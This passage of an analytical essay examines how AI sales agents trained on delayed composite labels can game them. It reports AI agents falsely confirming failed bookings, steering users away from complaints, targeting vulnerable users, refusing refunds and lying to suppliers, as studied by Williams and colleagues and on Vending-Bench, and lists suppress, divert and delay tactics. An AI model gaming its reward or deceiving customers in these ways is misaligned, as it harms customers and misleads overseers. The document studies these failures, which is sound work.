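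Regular retraining makes this worse. If the firm replaces its agent every month, no version's sales are more than a month old when its replacement arrives. The firm can still follow retired versions' sales for a year to see how much the delays in returns and complaints have changed between versions. That helps it judge how far to trust the correction for the current version, though a version trained harder on the label may depart further from the old pattern.

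The timing of early returns gives some warning of later ones, because a slower start suggests that more are still to come. In the example, 49% of the returns A receives in the first 30 days arrive in the first ten, compared with 41% for B. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, the firm would need about 600 returns per agent to detect this difference, or around 7,000 sales each. The timing doesn't show how many returns are still to come, and it wouldn't reveal the blenders that break on day 100.

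### When silence counts as success

L gives no points for the absence of a complaint, but some labels count silence as a success. A well-documented example is Fin, a customer service agent from the software company Intercom that also answers shoppers' questions and recommends products. Firms that use Fin pay $0.99 for each conversation it resolves.

Intercom recognises two kinds of resolution by Fin, its AI agent. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves and doesn't ask for more help within 24 hours of Fin's last answer, according to Fin's help page. Sher's earlier Intercom article, *Fin AI Agent resolutions*, used the same 24-hour period and called this outcome a soft resolution.

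If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the resolution, even in a later billing period. This rule is better than a label that closes for good after H days in that a late event can still correct it, but only if the customer returns to that conversation.

Intercom says that when a frustrated customer just leaves after an answer, it counts an assumed resolution and charges for it. It doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. A conversation in which the customer has asked for a person can also count as a resolution, if the firm has set Fin to collect information first and the customer stops replying without providing it.

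If Fin asks a customer to clarify what she needs and she never replies, Intercom records no resolution and makes no charge. This prevents some false successes, but optimising for resolutions would favour guessing what a customer wants over asking her, because only the guess would count as a resolution if she went silent. The rule's stated purpose is billing, but a vendor paid per resolution has a reason to choose versions of its agent that get more of them.

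Suppose 1,000 customers stop replying after an agent answers them, and 200 of them still have their problem. Of those 200, 100 give up, 40 return to the same conversation, and 60 email or telephone instead. The firm deducts only the 40 who returned to the conversation, so it records 960 resolutions, a rate of 96%, although the agent helped only 80% of the customers.

Users of Intercom's forum have described this gap. In an August 2026 post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, one user pointed out that the deduction misses someone who emails the firm three days later. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), an Intercom customer asked the company to report how many people open a new conversation within a chosen period, and added that even a confirmed resolution can turn out to be wrong once the person has tried the advice.

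Other posts dispute how resolutions are counted when a human employee joins a conversation. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a customer reports that Intercom marked 16 of 40 conversations as resolved by Fin, and that Fin hadn't solved nine of the 16. The customer puts the real rate at 12.5%, though seven out of 40 is 17.5%. A contributor to *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* attributes the disagreement to the 24-hour clock, which only the customer's replies affect, so Fin can keep the credit for a problem that an employee solved. These are individual complaints about small samples and don't show how often this happens. Intercom's rules do allow a resolution to stand after an employee joins, if Fin had already answered and the customer hadn't asked for more help.

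Intercom's reporting metrics count assumed and confirmed resolutions separately, so a firm can see how much of its resolution rate comes from customers who did not reply. The firm should also check the rate's denominator. In June 2026, Intercom announced that it would stop counting conversations in which Fin had no opportunity to answer. In *Update to Fin performance metrics*, Sher gives an example in which this change reduces the number of conversations counted from 750 to 500. The number of resolutions stays at 250, but the resolution rate rises from 33% to 50%.

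Zendesk adds an evaluation after the customer stops replying. *About automated resolutions for AI agents* sets waiting periods of up to 72 hours and excludes any conversation that has gone to a human. *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* separates "contained" resolutions, which the AI handled, from "verified" ones, which an evaluation has found complete and satisfactory. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, but its headline rate now includes both kinds, and it warns customers that the rate may rise.

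Checking the agent's answer is better than relying on the customer's silence, since an evaluator can notice that the agent never addressed the question. But an evaluation made within days has the same censoring problem as a 30-day return rate. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that her new router will work with her old telephone line, and she doesn't set it up until next month, the conversation can look satisfactory when it is evaluated.

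## Suppressing, diverting and delaying bad signals

A customer may return a blender late because it took three months to break, or because she wrote to the shop after a week and the agent asked her to give it another month. The firm's database looks the same in both cases.

The outcome of a sale is what happened to the customer, for example that she now owns a blender that leaks. The record is what the firm's systems hold about it. An agent can improve the record by improving the outcome, say by recommending a sturdier blender or showing her how to fit the seal. It can also improve the record while the blender goes on leaking, in three ways:

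- **Suppress:** the event never happens, although the customer still has a reason for it. The agent says the shop can't take back opened boxes, so she keeps headphones she doesn't want.
- **Divert:** the event happens where the firm doesn't count it. The agent gives an angry customer the manufacturer's telephone number, and she complains to the manufacturer.
- **Delay:** the event happens after the observation window closes. The agent tells her that a new mattress takes two months to soften, and she sends it back on day 70.

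Delaying a return suppresses it if the deadline passes in the meantime. A customer who waits two months for her mattress to soften may find that the shop accepts returns only within one month.

An agent can suppress, divert or delay bad signals without falsifying any record. If a customer gives up on a return, the database correctly shows no return, and an auditor who checks it against the warehouse will find no discrepancy. The auditor would have to ask the customer to learn that she had wanted to return the product. The agent also doesn't need access to the firm's systems or a conversation after the sale. It can tell a customer before she pays for headphones that most people dislike them for the first few weeks, which could delay a complaint or return.

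An agent that decides when to request a survey rating can also suppress bad ratings by asking only customers who have just thanked it, so unhappy customers leave without giving one.

### Three agents compared

The table gives invented results for three agents, each over 100 conversations. The firm can see every row except the second and the last.

| | Honest agent | Overselling agent | Overselling agent that also suppresses |
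| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purchases | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Purchases that don't suit the customer | 3 | 17 | 17 |
| Returns | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Recorded complaints | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Survey answers | 10, averaging 0.6 | 10, averaging 0.2 | 15, averaging 0.8 |
| L | 19 | 19 | 34 |
| Customer value | 16 | 10 | 6 |

With the weights in L, the honest agent earns 20 − 2 − 2 + 3 = 19 points. The overselling agent earns 35 − 9 − 8 + 1 = 19, and the one that also suppresses bad signals earns 35 − 5 − 2 + 6 = 34. Here "suppresses" also covers diverting complaints.

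Customer value is the number of suitable purchases minus the number of unsuitable purchases that customers keep. Returned purchases count as 0, because the example assumes that customers return only unsuitable ones. The honest agent makes 17 suitable sales and leaves one customer with an unsuitable purchase, so its customer value is 16.

A label based on purchases alone would score overselling at 35 and honest selling at 20. The composite label removes that advantage, because the 15 extra purchases bring seven more returns, three more complaints and lower survey scores, which together subtract 15 points. The two agents then tie, so optimising for the composite label would not favour the honest agent, even though its customers are much better off.

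Suppression then adds 15 points. Four fewer returns add 4, three fewer complaints add 6, and higher survey scores add 5. Survey scores can rise even if customers are no happier. The overselling agent still has 18 customers whose purchases suit them, and if it sends most of its survey invitations to them, it could get 13 top scores, one neutral score and one lowest score, which average 0.8. Customer value falls from 10 to 6 because four more people keep something they should have returned.

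Increasing the complaint weight doesn't help. The honest agent and the suppressing agent each have one recorded complaint, so the suppressing agent stays 15 points ahead at any weight. If the firm doubles the weight to 4, the honest agent scores 17, the plain overselling agent 11 and the suppressing agent 32. Plain overselling now scores lower than honesty, but an overselling agent gains 21 points by adding suppression, up from 15.

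An agent that oversells also gains more from suppression. It loses 17 points to returns and complaints, while the honest agent loses 4. If each suppressed all its returns and complaints and its surveys didn't change, the overselling agent would score 36 and the honest agent 23. Only the deductions kept overselling from scoring higher than honest selling, so an agent that learns to avoid them has a reason to oversell again.

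Delay or diversion alone has a similar effect. If four of the overselling agent's nine returns arrive after the window closes, L is 23 instead of 19. Those customers get their money back, so customer value stays at 10. A statistical correction for late events may recover part of the difference in L. If three of the four complaints go to the manufacturer, L is 25, and a correction for late events will not recover the missing complaints.

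This is hard to police because good service can leave the same record. Suppose the overselling agent contacts four customers who are about to return something and solves their problems, so that the products now suit them. Returns fall from nine to five and L rises by 4 points, just as they would if the agent had talked those customers out of returning. But customer value rises to 14 if the agent helps them and falls to 6 if the agent obstructs their returns. A firm has to find out which of these happened before it treats a falling return rate as a success.

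### Training on users' reactions

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on customers' reactions can teach an agent to hide bad news. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on its best-rated and worst-rated replies.

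One of their four settings is close to a sales agent's work. A user asks for help with a booking, such as a flight, and the agent tries to make it with a software tool, but the tool returns an error. The user can't see this. If the agent mentions the error, the user tends to rate it badly. Over a few rounds of training, the agent learnt to avoid the bad rating in three ways:

- It said that the booking had succeeded.
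- It questioned whether the user should make the trip at all, for example by asking whether she really wanted to go to New York in such weather.
- It carried on as if nothing had gone wrong and asked her for more details.

The false confirmation delays the bad signal, since the user would presumably find out at the airport that she has no ticket, long after giving her rating. Asking for more details also delays it. Talking her out of the trip suppresses the signal, because a user who no longer wants a ticket has no reason to complain about not getting one.

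L would be only slightly better than an immediate rating at discouraging the false confirmation. Suppose no money changes hands when a booking fails, and every customer answers a survey straight after the chat. A customer who is told about the error gives the lowest rating, so honesty scores −0.5 on L. A customer who believes she has a ticket gives the top rating, so the lie scores 0.5, minus 2 points if she complains within the window. The lie therefore scores higher on average unless at least half of these customers complain. Talking her out of the trip could score the same 0.5 without the risk of a complaint, which would give it the highest average score of the three.

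In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The agent learnt to leave out the negative consequences, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it shows a risk for any delayed label, because the agent raised its later ratings by changing what users did before they gave them.

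The starting model behaved well almost all the time in most settings, and better-rated replies arose during training only through random variation. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### Targeting the few people it works on

In a third setting, simulated users told a chatbot about problems such as drug use. Many real people would prefer honest advice to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the simulated users into two groups. One group gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful plans, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on it. The other group came across as independent and didn't reward such encouragement.

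Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the chatbot learnt to recognise them from the conversation. It encouraged their harmful plans and behaved properly with everybody else. The researchers saw little sign of the effect weakening as the group shrank. The descriptions didn't have to mention gullibility, as long as something in the conversation distinguished the two groups.

The chatbot behaved this way because it maximised the label. Encouraging 2% of users earned extra points, but encouraging the other 98% would have earned poor ratings, so it scored highest by treating the two groups differently.

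A sales agent could gain in the same way by learning which customers accept a refusal. It would refund a customer who quotes consumer law in the first message, but cite the opened-box policy to refuse one who apologises for bothering it. The groups that more often took no action in the UK survey, such as people struggling financially, would be likely targets, even though nobody would have told the agent to look for them.

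If the agent mistreats 2% of customers in this way and serves the others as before, the firm's average survey score and complaint rate will hardly move. Each refusal may be polite and cite a real policy, so a reviewer who comes across one could take it for routine. To notice the pattern, she would have to compare how the agent treated different people who asked for the same thing.

### Filters and safety training

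Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. The models then did better on safety tests, but their harmful behaviour remained largely intact even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. A firm that relied on the tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The other remedy was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with written principles, one that scored harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

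In the booking setting, the filter stopped the agent from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. But the agent learnt to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to recognise. The researchers point out that users would probably have discovered the lies eventually, whereas a user who decides against a trip has nothing to discover. Customers were therefore less likely to report the behaviour that remained. A composite label that counts complaints creates much the same pressure, because it penalises the deceptions that customers discover.

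Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. On public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, models trained on user feedback often scored much like the original model. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs from the kinds of conversation the model was trained on, because these contain the cues that set off the behaviour.

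When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before it answered, it almost always justified encouraging a vulnerable user by appealing to that user's own good, even if it had to misread the situation to do so. Its reasoning very rarely led it to reject the harmful answer. A sales agent might similarly reason that a customer will be happier if she keeps the product. Such written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, so it is weak evidence for or against intent.

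The experiments involved no real users, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase. So the study is good evidence that a model can learn from ratings to conceal failures, but it provides little evidence about how well a model could manage a customer's behaviour over a 60-day window.

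Studies with people make the basic effect more credible. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated their answers. The first ratings in Liang and colleagues' human study of shopping chatbots also suggest this effect.

### Refunds on Vending-Bench

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has published several accounts of models deciding whether to refund customers. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Unhappy customers can write at any time to demand a refund. In a version called the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

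The score is based on money alone rather than a composite, and the model is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. Unlike in L, a complaint has no direct effect on the score, while a refund immediately reduces the balance. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as influences on sales, but doesn't mention how the machine's operator treated earlier customers. The setup therefore tests what a capable model does when it is told how it is scored and there is no clear penalty for ignoring people.

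The reports from 2026 describe a wide range of behaviour. The balances in the table are averages from the version without competitors.

| Model | Reported handling of refunds | Average final balance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Avoided them | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Denied them | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Paid $8.54 in total over six Arena runs | $11,182 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Paid $655 and still won | $9,619 |
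| Grok 4.7 | Refused most of them | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused them | $9,235 |

These reports vary in quality. The entry for Opus 4.6 comes from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, and Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds that the model promised one customer a $3.50 refund and never sent it. An unkept promise can both delay and suppress further complaints, since the customer waits for the money and may eventually forget about it.

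Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) bases its claim about Opus 4.7 on a post by Sam Altman, who was citing Andon Labs' results. Altman heads OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, so he had an obvious interest in contrasting Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5, which he said had won with clean tactics. However, Andon Labs also describes GPT-5.5 as scoring well without misconduct.

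TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports the figures for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and credits them to Andon Labs. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring emails about refunds would save money and tokens, with no clear penalty. If both totals cover the same six runs, Opus 5 paid customers about $1.42 per run and GPT-5.6 Sol paid them about $109. Even the larger amount is about 1% of what GPT-5.6 Sol typically earned in a year without competitors. Opus 5 therefore gained very little by ignoring its customers, and GPT-5.6 Sol still finished ahead of it after paying them.

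The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Besides refusing refunds, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers about the prices others had offered. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up, so these are unlikely to be slips of memory. Grok 4.7 also wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from the suppliers who sent them by mistake. GPT-6 Sol sold stock it had promised to pull. If someone had complained about that stock, the promise would have ended the complaint while the product stayed in the machine.

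An instruction to maximise money doesn't always produce this conduct. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), however, found that Opus 4.8 behaved better than several earlier Claude models but earned less. Models given the same goal treated customers very differently, presumably because of how their developers trained them. These comparisons can't show how much money misconduct brings in, because each model had only about five or six runs and the models differ in many ways.

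Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 as reasoning that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that reasons like this might treat real customers better. But it might also find other excuses, since Andon Labs reports that Fable 5 rationalised misconduct more than any other model it had tested, often while stating that the conduct was wrong.

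Fable 5 lied to suppliers and proposed fixing prices with competitors, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoided misconduct that was easy to detect, regardless of the harm, and cautions against reading too much into one evaluation. If the speculation is right, a firm's agent would be more likely to stall a refund request with polite questions than to destroy complaint records, because stalling is harder to detect.

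### Would L have protected the vending customers?

L deducts points for complaints, but whether that would have prevented this depends on what the firm records when a customer writes in. Suppose she emails that the machine kept her $3, and the firm logs her email as a complaint. The agent has lost 2 points whatever it does next. If it refunds her, the firm also records a return and deducts another point. If it refuses, she may write again, but L counts a complaint only as 0 or 1, so a second email doesn't lower the score further.

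The survey can offset this. If the refund would move her answer from the lowest score to the highest, it adds a full point and the agent breaks even. But most customers don't answer surveys, so on average the agent scores higher on L by refusing a refund to a customer who has already complained.

If the firm doesn't count the first email as a complaint, refusing the refund lowers L by 2 points if the customer escalates and leaves it unchanged if she gives up, while granting the refund lowers L by 1 point. Leaving surveys aside, refusing therefore gives a higher average L than refunding if fewer than half of the refused customers make a complaint that the firm records. With only $3 at stake, most people would probably give up.

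L counts every return as a bad event. A return is evidence that a sale went wrong, but it also repairs some of the damage. In the three-agent example, an unsuitable purchase leaves the customer a point worse off if she keeps it and no worse off if she returns it. An agent that handles only the sale can reduce returns mainly by selling better or by discouraging customers in advance. An agent that also handles refunds can reduce returns by refusing them, and each avoided return raises L by the same amount either way.

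### When people obstruct customers

Human organisations also make it hard for customers to leave or get their money back. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC had accused the company of enrolling millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent and knowingly making it difficult to cancel. The settlement included a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in customer refunds. Amazon did not admit wrongdoing.

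According to the FTC's complaint, a customer who wanted to cancel an Amazon subscription online had to get through four pages, six clicks and 15 options. Amazon staff called the process Iliad, after Homer's long poem. A process like this suppresses a signal because a customer who gives up on the third page still doesn't want the subscription, but the firm records another month's payment and no cancellation.

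The obstacle need not be deliberate. In Stomp's *How long to refund $2.80?*, two customers in Singapore say vending machines sold them partly filled cups of apple juice. One, who bought his on June 30, repeatedly asked the operator for a refund and kept hearing that the finance team was dealing with it. By July 21 he had received no update, and he eventually got his $2.80 back by disputing the charge with his credit card company. The operator said it was reviewing its refund process, and the article gives no evidence that the delay was deliberate.

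The operator's intentions don't affect the label. Under a 14-day window, the refund would have come too late to count, and it would have gone through a card company's dispute process instead of the operator's own refund system. An optimiser choosing between refund procedures by their scores would select this one over a procedure that paid the customer the next day. He wondered how many others "just simply give up" over such a small sum.

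## The argument that a strong optimiser defeats any fixed composite

A firm can respond to each trick by adding a component. It can count refunds that go through a card company, log every email that mentions a problem, and have a separate system send the surveys. Each addition closes a gap in the label. The pessimistic view is that the firm never closes the last gap, and that an agent trained hard enough will find whichever one remains. The argument has four premises:

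1. The label depends only on records.
2. Some behaviour raises the label without raising customer value.
3. Some of that behaviour pays better than honest improvement.
4. A strong enough optimiser finds it.

If all four hold, enough optimisation pressure will make the label rise while customer value stalls or falls, however many components the label has. The argument assumes that the firm doesn't change the formula while the agent learns to exploit it.

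The first premise is true by construction. Software calculates L from a few database entries, so two customers with the same entries get the same score even if one is delighted and the other has overpaid. Adding expert reviews and price comparisons doesn't change this, because they are just more entries. But the premise proves little by itself, because if every loss to a customer left a trace somewhere, the firm could in principle weight the traces so that the label matched customer value exactly.

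### Hackable pairs of rewards

The second premise has a mathematical counterpart in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which compares a proxy reward with the true reward over a set of policies. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it can include chance, such as mentioning the warranty in 30% of conversations. The two rewards are hackable if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. If no such switch exists, they are unhackable, and the designer can accept any improvement in the average proxy reward without lowering the average true reward.

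One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. Rewarding it only for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any change that raises the reward leaves at least as many rooms clean. Rewarding it only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. In this setting, a reward can safely leave things out only if their combined importance is no greater than that of any single thing it includes. L leaves out needless warranties, expensive credit and cheaper alternatives, which can easily matter more to a customer than one purchase.

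The condition becomes much stricter when an agent can mix behaviours. Suppose a shop has three sales scripts with these average results per ten conversations:

| Script | Label | Customer value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful matching | 3 | 2 |
| Quick recommendation | 2 | 1 |
| Brief answers | 0 | 0 |

The label ranks the scripts correctly, so a firm that must use one script for everyone can rely on it. But an agent could use careful matching in 60% of conversations and brief answers in the rest, giving a label of 1.8 and a customer value of 1.2. Switching to quick recommendations for everyone would then raise the label to 2 and lower customer value to 1. To rule this out, the label would have to match the relative sizes of the gaps in customer value between scripts, as well as their order.

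Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for environments with finitely many situations and actions. If the set of policies being considered includes some policy and every slight variation in its probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Adding components to the composite doesn't help unless it makes the rankings identical, because the firm still trains on one number. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the maximum, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help either.

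Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies helps. For such lists, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has at least one useful unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently, by treating some as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem by requiring that the policies also differ in more than one direction, which rules out a list made only of different mixtures of the same two scripts. A short list makes unhackability easier to achieve. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves its repaired proxy unhackable by comparing only two policies, the original one and the one that maximises the proxy.

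A firm that chooses between ten approved scripts is therefore better placed than one that lets training adjust every reply. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. To check whether L is suitable, the firm would need to know how the scripts affect customers.

A firm that trains its agent on simulated customers could get misleading results even with a perfect label. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* studies when an imperfect simulator ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. With a rich set of policies, this is essentially unavoidable, as it is with proxy rewards. With a finite list of policies, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy don't guarantee a safe simulator. The paper finds that a weaker kind of safety is possible if the agent plans only a limited distance ahead.

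Under these theorems, rewards can be hackable even when full optimisation does no harm. In the three-script example, an agent trained to maximise the label would end up using careful matching, which is also best for customers. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The definition counts every mismatch, including useful behaviours with a low proxy reward that the agent would probably never discover; their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

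For L, tactics such as selling needless warranties and talking unhappy customers out of returns are better evidence for the second premise than the theorem is.

### When gaming costs more than honest service

The third premise is much less certain. An agent has no reason to game a label if helping customers raises it more. In the simple models of effort, good service is the better choice when it improves several components at once and each trick improves only one. Extra components strengthen that advantage if they make gaming take more effort, but how much more depends on how the tricks interact.

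Suppose that in 100 conversations, exaggerating a product's quality brings ten extra sales, six extra returns and two extra complaints, and that lower survey scores subtract 3 points. With the weights in L, the agent gains 10 points and loses 6 + 4 + 3 = 13. Better matching would add 2 points, so honest service scores higher.

The agent may then learn to avoid the deductions. If discouraging returns uses up messages that would have brought 2 points of sales, while calming complainers and steering survey invitations to happy customers lose 1 point each, exaggeration with all three tactics raises the label by 10 − 4 = 6 points. The losses add up in this example. If the firm added more components and the agent could neutralise each by losing another point, the firm would need five to bring the gain below the 2 points from honest service.

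Now suppose the tactics conflict. Discouraging returns angers customers, so complaints rise from two to five. The agent can calm complainers only by offering refunds, which raises returns from six to eight. Its best combination is to calm complainers and steer the surveys, which scores 10 − 8 − 1 − 1 = 0 points. Three components therefore deter exaggeration when the tactics conflict, but not when the tactics are independent. Manheim had this case in mind when he expected mixed measures to be harder to game.

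A trick that works on every component defeats both kinds of defence. If one extra sentence keeps customers from noticing that they overpaid, that single message removes all 13 points of deductions.

The relative gains from honest improvement and gaming can also change during training. An agent that starts out recommending unsuitable laptops can gain a lot by asking better questions. Once it recommends the best laptop almost every time, it has little left to gain honestly, so even a small gain from gaming can be larger. The third premise therefore becomes more plausible as an agent improves, unless the opportunities for gaming run out first. GPT‑6 Astra's record balance on Vending-Bench suggests that honest behaviour can still score higher than gaming, but that benchmark measures money rather than a composite.

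### Optimisation pressure

The fourth premise is trivial if "strong enough" just means strong enough to find the tactic. It is then true of any tactic within the agent's reach, but the firm can't learn from it whether its own training will find the tactic, because that depends on how much optimisation pressure the firm applies.

Suppose a profitable trick appears in one reply out of 10,000. If an agent drafts 16 replies and sends the one with the highest predicted label, there is about a 0.16% chance that any of the drafts contains the trick. A reinforcement learning run with a million replies would produce it about 100 times at the original rate, and each success could make it more common.

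Weak optimisers sometimes find such tricks too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which the model was not retrained, but a revised prompt used the vocabulary that an AI judge favoured. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They optimised a language model against a reward model trained on a "gold standard" reward, so they could track both scores. The learned reward kept rising, while the gold-standard score rose at first and then fell. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), this pattern was less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data.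 By analogy, a better composite label could postpone or soften the decline without preventing it.

Later work shows that results don't always rise and then fall. Wahi summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of systems that generate several answers and pick the one with the highest score. Depending on the errors in the score, more selection can lead to steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. For instance, an error that adds the same amount to every answer's score does no harm because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

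Karwowski and colleagues used small artificial environments, such as grids and decision trees, to look for cases where optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They generated random pairs of rewards, blended each pair in different proportions to create proxies, and varied the optimisation pressure. The pattern appeared in 19.3% of 30,400 results. This figure doesn't estimate the rate for sales agents, because a firm doesn't choose its label at random and its agent has far more options. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which five of nine hand-built proxies led to reward hacking.

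### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. While an agent has room to improve everything, raising the proxy usually raises the true reward too. Once the agent reaches a limit, it can raise the proxy further only by trading one thing for another, and that trade may lower the true reward.

In the earlier example of matching and coaxing, a unit of effort adds 0.3 to the label if it goes to matching and 0.5 if it goes to coaxing, but customers benefit only from matching. Suppose the agent starts with no effort on either and always moves in the direction that raises the label fastest. It increases matching and coaxing in the ratio 3 to 5 until it has used up its one unit of effort, with 0.375 on matching and the label at 0.425. It can then raise the label only by moving effort from matching to coaxing. When the label reaches its maximum of 0.5, matching has fallen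 to zero and customers have lost everything they had gained.

If the firm stopped at the limit, customers would keep that gain. Karwowski and colleagues use the geometry to derive a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall. The label and customer value each point in a direction, and the angle between them measures how much they disagree. If that angle is at most 30 degrees, any change within 60 degrees of the label's direction is safe, because it can't be more than 90 degrees from customer value. In the example the angle is 59 degrees, so only changes within 31 degrees of the label's direction are certain to be safe. Moving effort from matching to coaxing is 76 degrees from the label's direction, so a cautious firm would stop rather than make that change.

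To use such a rule, a firm needs an upper limit on the angle, which it can't calculate without knowing something about customer value. If the limit is too low, the firm stops optimising too late, and if it is too high, the firm gives up improvements that would have been safe.

### Rare, extreme errors

Developers often limit optimisation pressure by penalising a model for moving away from its original behaviour. They usually measure that movement by KL divergence, which is small when the original model would also have been likely to give the new model's replies. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty can fail when the errors in a reward have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are rare but more common than they would be under an exponential distribution.

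Suppose the chance that a label overstates customer value by more than x points is 1 ÷ x³. If an agent causes overstatements above 100 points in 1% of conversations, its average label rises by about 1.5 points, with a KL divergence of roughly 0.08. If it instead causes overstatements above 1,000 points in 0.1% of conversations, the average rises by the same 1.5 points, but the divergence is about 0.013. By targeting rarer and larger overstatements, the agent can get the same reward with a smaller and smaller measured change in its behaviour, while customers gain nothing. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

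L avoids this extreme case because it always lies between −2.5 and 1.5. A label based on money is more vulnerable, since a few enormous orders can dominate an average. But capping the label has a drawback. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses. L has the same weakness, because it scores a bad loan the same as a bad lamp, even though the loan can do the customer far more harm.

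They also prove that if the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes the true reward as large as one likes. Their tests of two open reward models suggested light tails. Using the best adversarial text they found for one model 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.026, while producing a KL divergence of more than 13.

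Kwa and colleagues think the decline that Gao and colleagues measured probably occurred because the errors weren't independent of quality. A sales label has the same problem. A false claim about a television raises the label by misleading the customer, so the same claim causes both the error in the label and the harm to her.

### A label that worked on past sales

A sensible firm would check a label against past conversations before training on it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this kind of check. It defines a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy, such as the old agent. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it achieves less true reward than the base policy.

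This test is more practical than that of Skalse and colleagues. A label fails only if fully optimising for it leaves customers worse off than they were with the old agent, so misranking two obscure policies isn't enough to fail it.

In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars try to improve the traffic on a motorway. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when the cars drive as people do. But when the cars were trained to maximise average speed, they learnt to block the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely, while drivers stuck on the slip roads waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block slip roads, so this problem did not show up in the original data.

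The same can happen to a label that a firm has validated on past sales. The table shows a hypothetical shop before and after its agent learns to sell a warranty that customers don't need.

| Result of the conversation | Label | Customer value | Old agent | New agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable purchase | 1 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Unsuitable purchase and a complaint | −1 | −1 | 2% | 2% |
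| Needless warranty that the customer never questions | 1 | −1 | 0.1% | 20% |
| No purchase | 0 | 0 | 87.9% | 68% |

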